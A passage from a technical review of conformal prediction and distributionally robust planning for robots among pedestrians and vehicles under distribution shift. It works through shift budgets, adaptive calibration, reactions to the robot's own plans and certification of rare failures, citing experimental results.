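where q(p) is the p-quantile of the calibration distribution. The level rises by ρ because the most harmful use of the fraction ρ is to take errors that were below the threshold and move them above it. The designer has to cover that many extra cases in advance.

With 99 scores, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the designer uses the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. A new score from the old conditions would be within this threshold 95% of the time, and the shift can lower this by at most 5 percentage points. Aolaritei and colleagues' formula is slightly more cautious and gives the 96th.

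By the same reasoning, if the designer has made no correction and η is zero, coverage falls by at most ρ. With ρ = 0.05, a 90% region still contains the truth at least 85% of the time. In this case ρ limits the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, including a collision. If the limit applies to whole trajectories of pedestrians who ignore the robot, no plan's collision probability can rise by more than ρ, whichever method produced the plan.

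At strict risk levels, ρ is hard to accommodate because it is subtracted from the accepted risk δ. No finite threshold is guaranteed to be enough unless ρ is smaller than δ. A designer who accepts a 1% risk and sets ρ to 0.5% has to calibrate at 0.5%, which requires at least 199 scores instead of 99. Justifying such a small ρ is even harder, because it takes roughly 1,600 encounters in the new conditions to tell a miss rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and a designer with that many could calibrate on them directly.

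The budget η applies to the scores, which can change much more than the pedestrians' positions do. Suppose a predictor estimates a pedestrian's velocity from two positions half a second apart and extrapolates two seconds ahead. If a shift can move each position by 10 cm, the prediction can move by 90 cm and the score by a metre. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that the budget for the scores must be the budget for the data times the largest factor by which the score can amplify a change in the data. In their image-recognition experiments, estimates of this factor were so large that they used 2 instead. That was enough for the noise they added, but no proof supports it.

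### Reweighting familiar outcomes

An f-divergence budget limits how much the relative frequencies of outcomes may change. Cauchois and colleagues worked out the conformal correction for such budgets in *Robust Validation* (2024). One common example is the χ² divergence, the variance of the ratio between an outcome's new and old probabilities. If this divergence is at most r, a region with coverage p can drop to

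p − √(r p(1 − p))

With r = 0.25, the ratio typically differs from 1 by about a half. A 90% region may then cover only 75% of cases, while a 99% region still covers at least 94%. To guarantee 90% coverage after the shift, the designer has to calibrate at about 97.6%.

This χ² budget suits changes in the mix of familiar behaviour, such as more joggers on the pavement. It can't cover new behaviour, because the divergence is infinite if deployment can produce an error that was impossible during calibration. Aolaritei and colleagues criticise f-divergences in general for this limitation, but total variation is an f-divergence that doesn't have it.

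### Calibrated on straight driving, tested on turns

Long and colleagues tested shift budgets on the nuScenes driving data. They calibrated on 1,000 trajectories of vehicles driving straight and tested on turning vehicles. Their constant-speed predictor can't predict a turn, and the 0.9-quantile of its error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres. The table gives averages over 1,000 calibrations with δ = β = 0.1.

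| Method | Shift budget | Radius of the region | Average coverage | Calibrations that reached 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | None | 20.3 m | 66.9% | 0% |
| Conformal, Hoeffding | η = 8 m | 31.1 m | 91.8% | 96.6% |
| Robust, tuned | η = 8 m | 31.5 m | 92.3% | 99.1% |
| Conformal, marginal only | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 30.2 m | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Conformal, Hoeffding | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 36.7 m | 96.9% | 100% |
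| Robust, tuned | η = 5 m, ρ = 0.05 | 33.1 m | 94.1% | 99.9% |

Without a budget, the region missed a third of the turning vehicles. With a budget of η = 8 metres, the conformal and robust regions were almost the same size, as expected from the formulas.

With the second budget, the robust region was 3.6 metres smaller than the conformal one. ρ and Hoeffding's correction both raise the conformal quantile level, here to 98.4%, where there are few recorded errors. The robust method takes the 95% quantile of the recorded errors and adds a tuned distance, which the published radii suggest was about 3 metres. With the exact correction, the conformal method would use about the 96% quantile, and interpolating between the published radii gives a region of about 31.5 metres, smaller than the robust one. As in the tests without shift, the robust method's advantage seems to come from comparing it with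 a conformal method that uses a loose inequality.

The 8-metre budget was too small. The 0.9-quantile moved by 9.5 metres, so some errors must have moved by more than 8, and the theorem doesn't apply. Both methods still reached their targets because each had also added about 3 metres for sampling error, and part of that made up the difference. The exact correction adds only about 1 metre, so with the same budget its region would have been about 29.2 metres, probably too small for the turning vehicles.

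Another shift, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore, was harmless and changed the 0.9-quantile only from 23.9 to 23.7 metres. Long and colleagues explain that this predictor's error depends on how vehicles move rather than the city they are in. A designer who had added 8 metres to allow for the change of continent would have made the region a third larger unnecessarily.

### Where the budgets came from

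These results would be more impressive if Long and colleagues had fixed the budgets before seeing any turning vehicles. They give no rule for choosing the nuScenes budgets or the robust radius. They report that every budget that reached 90% average coverage gave a region of 30 to 31 metres, but they could only compare budgets this way by trying them on the turning vehicles. For a similar test on images, they say they chose η and ρ so that the marginal method would reach 90% coverage at the mildest level of corruption.

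The driving experiment therefore measures how much a suitable budget enlarges the region, but doesn't show that a designer could find such a budget in advance. With 1,000 turning trajectories, the designer wouldn't need a budget, because calibrating on them with the exact correction would give a region of just under 31 metres, with a guarantee.

The image test also shows how coverage falls when the shift exceeds the budget. Long and colleagues calibrated on clean photographs and tested on photographs with noise, blur or fog at five levels of severity. As the noise increased, ordinary conformal coverage fell from 87% to 50%. A robust conformal method with a budget for both kinds of change met the calibration-conditional target at the two mildest levels for all three kinds of corruption, but not at the highest levels. Its coverage fell more slowly, partly because its prediction sets were often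 too large to be informative. Even with the mildest blur, the set included all 1,000 categories in 34% of calibrations.

Aolaritei and colleagues had the same difficulty with a real shift, in which a program had to recognise animals photographed by cameras in new locations. They tried a grid of values for η and ρ on the new photographs to find which reached 90% coverage. The best choices gave prediction sets of about 7 of the 182 categories. They leave estimating the budget automatically to future work.

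### Generating calibration data for the current conditions

A fixed budget has to cover the worst conditions the designer expects, even on an ordinary day. Rahaman and colleagues try to reduce the shift itself, by generating calibration data that match the conditions the robot is in. They assume that the robot can observe a number that describes those conditions, such as the traffic density. Their method has four steps:

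1. Before deployment, train a diffusion model on prediction errors from a range of conditions. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, and this one takes the observed number as an input.
2. During the trip, measure the number and generate several hundred synthetic errors for it.
3. Combine these errors into scores for whole trajectories and compute the usual conformal threshold.
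4. Widen the threshold by a bound on the distance between the synthetic scores and real ones.

The shift budget then has to cover only the generator's mistakes, instead of the whole difference between summer and winter.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in ORCA, a simulator in which moving agents steer around one another. A simulated car shared a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, one of which came towards it in the car's lane. In ten test environments, the obstacles moved slightly faster than in the original calibration data and headed for goals that shifted sideways between environments. Rahaman and colleagues trained the generator on five of these environments and held out the other five. The car identified its environment from the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. The target was 90% coverage for the whole run.

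In the comparison, the planner of Lindemann and colleagues, calibrated once on the original data, frequently violated the safety constraint when it had to follow a plan fixed at the start. A planner that used synthetic errors without widening the threshold also violated it. Replanning reduced collisions even where coverage had deteriorated, because the car could correct its course. With the wider thresholds, the car stayed almost perfectly safe and the target coverage held in all ten environments. Rahaman and colleagues plot the violation rates but don't give the numbers.

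Synthetic data alone were therefore not enough, and the guarantee depends on how much the designer widens the threshold. Rahaman and colleagues tried two ways of choosing that amount. One estimates the generator's error from a sample of real scores in the new conditions. The theorem assumes that this error is known, so the guarantee doesn't account for a poor estimate from a small or unrepresentative sample.

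Rahaman and colleagues add a theoretical bound on the 2-Wasserstein distance to the threshold, as though no score could move further. But this distance averages squared movements, so some scores can move further than the bound. A 2-Wasserstein distance of 10 cm, for example, allows 4% of the scores to move by 50 cm. The Lévy–Prokhorov model provides a valid correction, because if the distance is r, at most a fraction (r/η)² of the scores can move by more than η. With r = 10 cm and η = 50 cm, the designer would have to add 50 cm to the threshold, rather than 10 cm, and also raise the quantile level by 4 percentage points. The good safety record is evidence that the wider regions worked in this simulator, but the theorem doesn't explain that record.

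The method also fails if the observed number doesn't reflect the shift. Sideways speed, for example, can indicate that obstacles are drifting across the corridor, but not that they have started to brake without warning. Generating the errors also slows planning. Each planning step took 42 milliseconds without generation and under half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated errors, while the simulation's time step was an eighth of a second. A real car would probably have to generate the errors in advance or less often.

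### Adjusting the region as errors arrive

Adaptive conformal prediction needs neither a shift budget nor a description of the conditions. The robot compares each prediction with what happened and adjusts the next prediction region. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the method in 2021, and *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) presents an MPC planner based on it.

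At each time step t, the robot computes a threshold from its past errors at risk level δₜ. It then updates that level:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

δ is the target risk level, eₜ is 1 if the region missed the truth and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.045, which enlarges the next region, and a success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so δₜ stays level only if one region in ten misses.

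Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average miss rate = δ + (δ₀ − δ_T)/(γT)

where δ₀ is the starting level and δ_T the level after the last update. The level can't fall far below zero, because at zero the region becomes infinite and can't miss, and δₜ then rises again. It therefore never drops below −γ, which means that the average miss rate is at most δ + (δ₀ + γ)/(γT). After 1,000 steps with δ₀ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, this limit is 10.3%.

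The argument assumes nothing about the pedestrians, who can change their behaviour as often as they like. Dixit and colleagues use it to show that if their planner always finds a plan, the probability of being safe, averaged over time steps, is at least 1 − δ minus a term that shrinks as the trip gets longer.

However, the formula doesn't spread the misses evenly. With a learning rate of 0.005, each miss lowers δₜ by only 0.0045. A robot that starts at δₜ = 0.1 can therefore miss up to 23 times in a row before its region becomes infinite. If it updates ten times a second, its regions could be wrong for more than two seconds. If a pedestrian first stands still for 20 seconds, 200 correct predictions raise δₜ from 0.1 to 0.2, and the robot can then miss up to 45 times in a row when she sets off.

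Rahaman and colleagues object that adaptive methods guarantee only an average over time, which doesn't ensure safety at each moment. A long-run miss rate of 10% still allows a run of misses, and a robot that hits someone during that run can't make up for it with good predictions afterwards.

A larger learning rate shortens the runs but makes the regions change size abruptly. To address this, Dixit and colleagues run ten learning rates side by side and give more weight to those with the best recent coverage. They also replace the infinite region with the largest error physically possible in one step, given how fast the obstacle can accelerate. The guarantee then depends on that limit being correct.

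Prediction regions for times further ahead adapt late, because the robot can check a two-second prediction only two seconds after making it. The safety result avoids this delay by using only the regions one step ahead.

Dixit and colleagues tested their conformal planner on a simulated drone that had to dodge a frisbee, with 1,000 runs at each risk level. They compared it with their earlier distributionally robust planner and with a planner that assumed Gaussian errors. This is a rare direct comparison between a conformal and a distributionally robust planner, although neither used a certified set calibrated in advance.

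| Planner | Risk level δ | Runs in which it found a plan | Frisbee avoided in those runs | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal | 0.05 | 80.9% | 100% | 2.74 |
| Distributionally robust | 0.05 | 90.3% | 100% | 4.97 |
| Gaussian | 0.05 | 97.6% | 100% | 4.25 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.025 | 83.8% | 99.2% | 2.91 |
| Distributionally robust | 0.025 | 87.4% | 100% | 14.2 |
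| Gaussian | 0.025 | 97.1% | 100% | 5.27 |

Dixit and colleagues conclude that their adaptive planner is the least conservative because it let the frisbee come closest without being hit. But it also failed most often to find a plan, in 16% to 19% of runs, which they attribute to sudden changes in the size of its regions. If conservatism is measured by how often a planner fails to find a plan, the adaptive planner was the most conservative and the Gaussian planner the least.

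### Switching to a worst-case controller

A robot can also use its ordinary regions in familiar conditions and switch to a second controller when its inputs look unfamiliar. The second controller ignores the calibration data and plans for the worst case, as in robust control. The robot then needs large margins only after it switches, whereas a shift budget adds margin all the time.

The switch requires a score for how unfamiliar a situation is, such as the distance between the current sensor reading and the nearest one in the log, or the disagreement between several predictors. Conformal prediction can set the threshold that triggers the switch. Long and colleagues cite a 2025 safety filter by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy that calibrates its uncertainty threshold this way to keep robots out of situations unlike their training data.

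Calibrating on familiar data controls only the false alarm rate. Even a 1% rate per step, at ten steps a second, would make the robot switch controllers needlessly about once every ten seconds. Scoring each calibration trip by its most unfamiliar moment works better, because nineteen trips are then enough to set a threshold that causes a false alarm on at most 5% of familiar trips.

The missed alarms are more dangerous, and they can't be measured from a log of familiar trips. In the nuScenes test, the uncorrected region missed 33% of the turning vehicles. Even if a worst-case controller safely handled every turn that set off the alarm, and the alarm was equally likely to catch turns with large and small prediction errors, it would have to catch 70% of the turns to bring the misses down to 10%.

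Some shifts don't affect the inputs. Black ice can look like wet pavement, so the robot's cameras may show nothing unusual until people start to slip. The robot can detect this kind of shift by monitoring its prediction errors, but only after its regions have missed several times. If they normally miss 10% of independent encounters, the chance of five or more misses in ten is 0.16%, so that many misses would be strong evidence that something has changed.

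The alarm also has to come while the robot can still avoid a collision. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.5 seconds and 1.1 metres to stop. A pedestrian running towards it at 3 metres per second covers 4.5 metres in that time. To stay half a metre apart until it has stopped, the robot must start braking at least 6.1 metres away from her. If its ordinary plan has brought it to within 1.4 metres of her, the worst-case controller has no safe option left. Keeping a safe option available throughout the trip would require the ordinary planner to leave about 6 metres as well, so switching between the two would save little room.

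## When the plan changes how others behave

Calibration data describe how pedestrians behaved around the robot that collected the data. If the designer uses those data to change the robot's plan, pedestrians may behave differently, and the data would then no longer apply.

Suppose a delivery robot uses a prediction region with a radius of 2 metres, so it stays at least 2.5 metres from each pedestrian's predicted position. Most people ignore it, and in the logged data a radius of 0.8 metres would have contained their positions 90% of the time. The designer reduces the radius to 0.8 metres, and the robot now passes at 1.3 metres. At that distance some people step aside or stop, which the predictor doesn't account for, so the region would need a radius of 0.92 metres to contain 90% of positions.

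The old and new errors aren't exchangeable, because they come from encounters with robots that drive differently. An ambiguity set built from the old log can also fail when behavior changes. If people now end up 12 cm further to the left on average, the new distribution of their positions is at least 12 cm from the old one in Wasserstein distance. A ball with a 5 cm radius around the log that contained the old distribution can't contain the new one.

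Both methods also lose the advantage of having one set that is valid for every plan, because each plan now has its own distribution of pedestrian behaviour.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift, one the system itself causes. Its method alternates between deploying the controller and recalibrating on the resulting trajectories until the regions settle. At that point, the calibration data come from the policy in use. Before then, a region may be too small, like the 0.8-metre region above. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* notes this limitation in an iterative calibration method that is proven to converge but not to guarantee coverage after each update.

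### Leaving room for the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, guarantee safety after each update as well. They divide operation into episodes, each of which consists of many trips with the same plan:

1. Start with a radius large enough to be safe whatever the robot does.
2. Run the resulting plan and record the pedestrians' trajectories.
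3. Compute a calibrated quantile q of the prediction errors.
4. Bound how far the trajectories could move under the next plan, and add that distance to q to get the next radius.
5. Plan with the new radius and repeat.

The fourth step relies on a Lipschitz assumption, which says that a small change in the robot's position or controls has at most a proportionally small effect on the pedestrian's next position. It follows that there is a constant B for which

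shift in the pedestrian's path ≤ B × change in the robot's controls

where both sides use the largest value over the trip. The inequality compares the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two plans. Since the score is a distance, it can't grow by more than the shift.

The next plan depends on the next radius, which in turn depends on how much the plan changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues can search numerically for the smallest radius that leaves enough room. They also give a quicker formula, which assumes that each metre of radius changes the controls by at most L. With κ = BL, the new radius must satisfy

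r_new ≥ q + κ |r_new − r_old|

If κ is below 1 and q is below the old radius, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κ r_old) / (1 + κ)

The numbers in this delivery robot example are invented. Changing the robot's velocity by 1 metre per second moves a pedestrian by at most 0.5 metres, and changing the radius by 1 metre changes the robot's velocity by at most 0.5 metres per second. Then κ = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the first update gives (0.8 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.04 metres. The radius shrinks by 0.96 metres, from 2 to 1.04, so the formula adds a quarter of that, 0.24 metres, to the measured 0.8.

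| Episode | Radius in use | Measured quantile | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 0.80 m | 1.04 m |
| 1 | 1.04 m | 0.90 m | 0.93 m |
| 2 | 0.93 m | 0.91 m | 0.91 m |

The quantile rises as the robot passes closer, but the radius in use is always large enough.

The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − β over the recorded trips, that the next plan is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the planner finds one. This guarantee covers each episode separately, so with β = 0.05 the theorem alone would allow up to a 64% chance that at least one of 20 radii is too small. With 1,000 trips per episode, the real chance is much lower because the Hoeffding correction used in the method is conservative.

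Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges to a stable value if one exists, κ is below 1/3, and the sampling error vanishes. The limit of 1/3 comes from updates that increase the radius, and seems stricter than necessary. If the quantiles are exact and the radius starts above the stable value, it never drops below that value. Each update then multiplies the distance to the stable value by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is less than 1 for every κ below 1.

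### A car and a pedestrian, then six drones

Their first simulation lasts five seconds and involves a car and a pedestrian, who moves away faster when the car is closer. They deliberately use a predictor that does not account for this reaction. Each episode has 1,000 recorded runs, and the target is 90% coverage with 95% confidence.

The radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 units, and coverage stayed at the target. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without adding room for the reaction, coverage fell to almost zero in the early episodes and recovered once the radius settled. Calibrating only once gave a radius of about 0.54 units and coverage close to zero.

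Coverage therefore required the extra room. The test provides weaker evidence about collisions, because this pedestrian always moves directly away from the car and so mostly leaves the region in a harmless direction. Someone who steps into the car's path while trying to avoid it would be a harder case.

In the second simulation, a drone flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions. With 200 recorded flights per episode, the radius fell from 8 metres to 3.82 after one update and 1.02 after five. The drone's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Coverage stayed above 90%, and all test flights were safe.

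All test flights were also safe without the extra room, and even with a single calibration. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues say this is because the other drones had trained among cautious drones and changed their behaviour little between updates. The study is therefore weak evidence for the correction.

The guarantee is weaker still because the method calibrates a radius for each of the five drones and uses the largest, which doesn't guarantee that all five will stay within it on the same flight. If each drone stayed within it 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would do so only 59% of the time. Scoring each flight by the largest error among the five drones would fix this.

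The study also sets κ to 0.6 without deriving it. If that value were a valid bound, there would be only one stable radius, and recalibrating with or without extra room should approach it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues report a larger final radius without the extra room, so either sampling error caused the difference or 0.6 is too low.

### How far could a pedestrian's path shift?

The guarantee depends on B, which describes people the robot doesn't control. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for B from the Lipschitz constants of a single time step. B compounds over the trip, because a pedestrian who has shifted slightly also reacts slightly differently at the next step.

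The table gives the formula's results for the pedestrian in the paper's simulation, assuming the car stays at least 0.8 units away. The last column also assumes that this pedestrian's reaction never exceeds 1 unit per second in any direction, which is true in the simulation.

| Trip length | B: bound on the shift if the car's velocity changes by 1 unit per second | Largest shift physically possible |
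|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.1 units | 2 units |
| 2 s | 6.7 units | 4 units |
| 5 s | about 190 units | 10 units |
| 10 s | about 15,000 units | 20 units |

For the five-second trip in the study, κ would be below 1 only if a one-unit change in radius changed the car's velocity by less than about 0.005 units per second. The formula is therefore useless for a trip this long. If the car could come arbitrarily close to the pedestrian, B would have no finite value, because the pedestrian's escape direction reverses when the car moves from one side of them to the other.

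Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too conservative even for moderate trip lengths. They suggest running plans for a range of radii and using the steepest change observed. Under mild conditions, this gives a bound that holds with a stated confidence, so the safety guarantee holds with lower confidence.

This is straightforward in a simulator. On a real pavement, nobody can observe the same pedestrian, with the same intentions, under two different plans. The designer could instead compare error quantiles between groups of pedestrians who encounter different plans, since the guarantee only needs a limit on how much the quantile rises. But to measure how pedestrians react to close passes, the robot has to make them before anyone knows whether they are safe. Reducing the radius in small steps limits the danger, although each step still relies on an assumption about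 how pedestrians react at distances the robot hasn't tried.

The other constant, L, may have no finite value when there are several good routes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it for convex planning problems with a single best plan. A robot that can pass on either side may switch from left to right when the radius changes by a millimetre, so no finite L exists. The numerical search doesn't use L, but it must leave room for the whole switch. If the switch changes the robot's velocity by 2 metres per second and B is 0.5 metres per metre per second, the robot needs an extra metre of room.

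Frequent replanning would leave less time over which reactions can compound. But the method fixes the controls for the whole trip in advance, so its theorem doesn't cover a robot that adjusts its path as it watches the pedestrian.

### Including the robot in the prediction

Another approach is to predict the reaction. *SPARC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases its predictions on the states of both the car and the pedestrian and calibrates on their joint trajectories. In 100,000 simulated crossings, the car hit the pedestrian in 10.8% of runs when it used the predictions alone and in 1.6% when it also used 85% prediction regions.

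But the cars in the calibration data drove at constant speeds, while the controlled car slows down to avoid collisions. The two sets of crossings are therefore not exchangeable, even though the predictor takes the car's state into account. The predictor's errors could be larger in situations that the constant-speed cars rarely created.

*Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* uses a decision-dependent ambiguity set, meaning one that changes with the plan. The planner uses its own planned path to predict another vehicle's position and centres the set on that prediction, while the radius stays fixed. The paper describes this as the first decision-dependent ambiguity set for distributionally robust safe motion planning.

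The moving centre accounts for reactions like those in the training data, and the radius has to cover other reactions. The planner learned from data on a vehicle that changed lanes to avoid it, and was then tested with vehicles that cooperated, ignored it or tried to provoke a collision. With a suitable radius, it consistently kept the required distance, whereas a planner that assumed constant velocity often didn't.

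The paper also measures how different these behaviours are, using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that compares the averages of many smooth functions under two distributions. It was below 0.001 between samples of the same behaviour, 0.62 between cooperative and neutral vehicles, and 1.67 between cooperative and adversarial ones. With the usual scaling of the kernel, this distance can't exceed about 1.41, so the published values are presumably squared, which would make the distance between cooperative and adversarial vehicles 1.29. An ambiguity set with that radius excludes few distributions, so planning against it is close to robust control.

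### Learning whether a driver will brake

Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026) simplify the human driver's reaction to a choice between a few decisions, such as braking or driving on, in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*. The probability of each decision depends on the positions and speeds of both vehicles. In an earlier extended abstract, *Safe Interactive Motion Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Optimal Control*, they explain that in previous controllers of this kind the probability depended only on the human's last decision, so the robot could not influence it.

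The controller learns these probabilities from recorded encounters, then plans against every distribution within a set Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the estimate. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, based on the ratios between their probabilities. The maximum divergence, called the radius, comes from a bound on the learning error.

This bound shrinks slowly with more data. In the paper's simulated road crossing, with 95% confidence in the learning bound, a million encounters give a KL radius of 0.29. If the model estimates a 10% chance that the driver will continue, the set includes probabilities up to about 39%. A billion encounters reduce this to about 21%. With 1,000 encounters, the learning bound is outside the range for which the paper defines a radius, so there is no guarantee.

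In the simulation, both vehicles start 15 metres from the crossing at 20 km/h, and the controller plans six one-second steps with an accepted risk of 10%. The robust controller in the first row protects against every possible sequence of decisions.

| Controller | Expected cost | Robot crosses first | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 188.6 | 1.7% | 0% |
| Learned from 1,000 encounters | 45.3 | 50.0% | about 0% |
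| Learned from 1 million | 30.5 | 50.3% | 0.12% |
| Learned from 1 billion | 24.4 | 55.9% | 1.22% |
| Knows the true probabilities | 18.9 | 58.8% | 2.92% |

Ruling out very unlikely sequences of decisions removes most of the robust controller's cost. Börve and colleagues suggest that their bounds may be too conservative, because the remaining cost falls slowly. Even the controller that knows the true probabilities uses less than a third of the accepted risk, so ambiguity isn't the only source of conservatism.

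The guarantee also depends on the robot's policy. The learning bound limits the model's average error over the situations in the training data. If close approaches make up 5% of those situations, the error on them could be up to 20 times the average. A controller that creates many close approaches would then rely on the model in the situations where it may be least accurate.

Longer plans become difficult to compute. Two possible decisions at each step give 64 sequences over six steps and more than a million over 20. The method also assumes that the designer knows how a driver moves after each decision, so it covers uncertainty about whether the driver brakes but not about how hard the driver brakes.

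### Estimating the shift during the trip

Prashar's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (2024), describes a planner that enlarges a conformal region only when another vehicle starts to behave unexpectedly. The planner checks its recent prediction errors against a calibrated threshold. If an error exceeds the threshold, it estimates how much the interaction has changed the error distribution, measured by KL divergence, and recalibrates for every distribution within that divergence of the original.

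The planner has too few errors from the vehicle in front of it to estimate their distribution, so Prashar assumes that interaction multiplies every calibration error by

1 / (1 − γ exp(−d²/(2h²)))

where d is the distance between the vehicles, γ sets the strength of the interaction and h sets its range. With the thesis's values of γ = 0.2 and h = 8 metres, errors grow by 14% at 8 metres and by at most 25% at any distance.

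The safety guarantee depends on this formula, which Prashar calls a heuristic. If the formula were exactly right, the KL set would be unnecessary, because multiplying every error by 1.25 also multiplies the quantile by 1.25. The set protects against other changes of the same size, but the formula still determines that size.

Prashar tested the planner in BITS, a traffic simulator, on 100 scenes from the nuScenes driving data. The target was 80% coverage. The failure rate is the share of time steps in which the car was in a collision or off the road.

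| Planner | Coverage | Average closest distance | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for shift | 70% | 0.27 m | 22% |
| Shift estimated during the trip | 77% | 0.39 m | 16% |
| Large correction at all times | 93% | 0.43 m | 24% |

The adaptive planner recovered most of the lost coverage but still fell short of the target. The permanent correction had the highest coverage but also the most failures, because its large regions often left the car no room on the road, and it drove off.

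These results don't show how well the formula describes other drivers' reactions to the car, because Prashar created much of the shift by changing the other vehicles' speeds by up to 20%. That change would have increased the prediction errors even if no driver had reacted.

The formula also assumes that only distance matters. Prashar notes that if an uncooperative driver keeps approaching, the estimated shift and the region both grow, and the planner may run out of feasible paths when having one matters most.

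## Rare, severe and situation-specific failures

Even if the log matches the conditions in use and nobody reacts to the robot, a 95% region may not be safe enough for a real pavement. It misses one pedestrian in 20, those pedestrians can be any distance outside the region, and most of the misses may happen at night.

### Certifying one failure in a million

A delivery robot that passes 100 pedestrians a day and fails in one encounter in a million would fail about once in 27 years. To certify that rate without assumptions about the error distribution, the designer needs a log that meets the earlier condition (1 − δ)ᴷ ≤ β. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, it gives

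K ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,995,731

or about three million independent encounters. One robot would take 82 years to record them, and a thousand robots about a month. Marginal coverage would take 999,999 encounters, and Hoeffding's formula about 1.5 trillion.

Testing the finished system takes just as much data. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies the earlier Beta law for coverage to complete runs. This again requires three million runs if none fail, and 4.7 million if one does. In the paper's simulation, a car using five learned safety controllers to overtake other vehicles broke the safety rules in 2 of 50 runs, which supports 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 12%.

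A log of three million encounters may also produce a region too large to be useful. If the tracker malfunctions in one encounter in a thousand, as in the earlier example, a region allowed to miss only one encounter in a million has to cover the errors from these malfunctions, so its radius would be about a kilometre.

A better distribution-free method does not remove the need for data. Deo and Murthy (2025) point out in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* that a plan that fails less than once in K cases will often show no failures in K samples, even if it fails far more often than the designer accepts. In their test on a simulated supply network, plans optimised on 1,000 samples missed their target at every risk level below 1%, and all had a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000.

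### What an assumption about the tail provides

A distributionally robust planner can return a finite margin at δ = 10⁻⁶ from far fewer samples, but its size depends mostly on the tails the ambiguity set allows. The table gives the margin for a pedestrian whose errors towards the robot are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 30 cm. The divergence and Wasserstein sets are centred on exactly that distribution, so none of their margin comes from sampling error.

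| Distributions in the set | Margin at δ = 0.01 | Margin at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| The Gaussian alone | 0.70 m | 1.43 m |
| χ² divergence up to 0.25 | 1.01 m | 2.05 m |
| KL divergence up to 0.1 | 1.53 m | 134 m |
| Wasserstein distance up to 1 mm | 0.89 m | 1 km |
| Any with this mean and spread | 2.98 m | 300 m |

Even at δ = 0.01, the Wasserstein ball includes a distribution with kilometre-sized errors, because moving one encounter in a million by a kilometre changes the average by only a millimetre. The χ² set keeps the margin at about 2 metres because it can only make the Gaussian's errors more or less common, within a limit, and Gaussian errors of several metres are already almost impossible.

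Deo and Murthy prove that this pattern holds for a broad class of planning problems. As δ shrinks, the cost of planning against a Wasserstein or moment set grows like a power of 1/δ, even if the true distribution has light tails and the necessary cost grows only like a power of ln(1/δ). Planning against a KL set can cost even more. In the supply network with light-tailed demand, a KL radius of 0.1 raised costs by 33% at 95% reliability and by 120% at 99.2% reliability. With heavy-tailed demand, the increases were 235% and 9,067%.

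The small margins in the table therefore rely on the Gaussian tail. A χ² ball around the raw log would not have helped, because it can only reweight errors that have already occurred. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends that an ambiguity set for rare failures should at least include distributions that give them nonzero probability. Wasserstein balls do, but as the table shows, the resulting margin may be far too large to use.

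### Fitting the tail and checking it

Extreme value theory needs a weaker assumption than a Gaussian tail. For most common distributions, the scores above a high level u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(S > y) ≈ P(S > u) × (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. A positive ξ means that large errors become rare slowly, and a negative ξ means that errors have an upper limit. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, use this formula to extend a conformal threshold beyond the largest recorded score:

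1. Set u at the 95% quantile of the calibration scores.
2. Fit ξ and σ to the scores above u.
3. Compute a confidence interval for the (1 − δ/2)-quantile, with confidence 1 − δ/2, and use its upper end as the threshold.

If the interval is valid, the two allowances of δ/2 keep the total risk at or below δ. Pasche and colleagues tested the method with 1,000 to 10,000 scores and risk levels down to 10⁻⁵, where an ordinary conformal region would be infinite. Their most cautious version met its target on average in every test with exact base predictions, but fell slightly short in one case with a neural network's predictions. The method is less dependable with short logs, because only 50 of 1,000 scores lie above u. With logs of that length, the calculation ran into numerical problems in up to 85% of repetitions at the strictest risk level.

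This method needs less data but gives up the finite-sample guarantee. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes its coverage as asymptotic and subject to assumptions.

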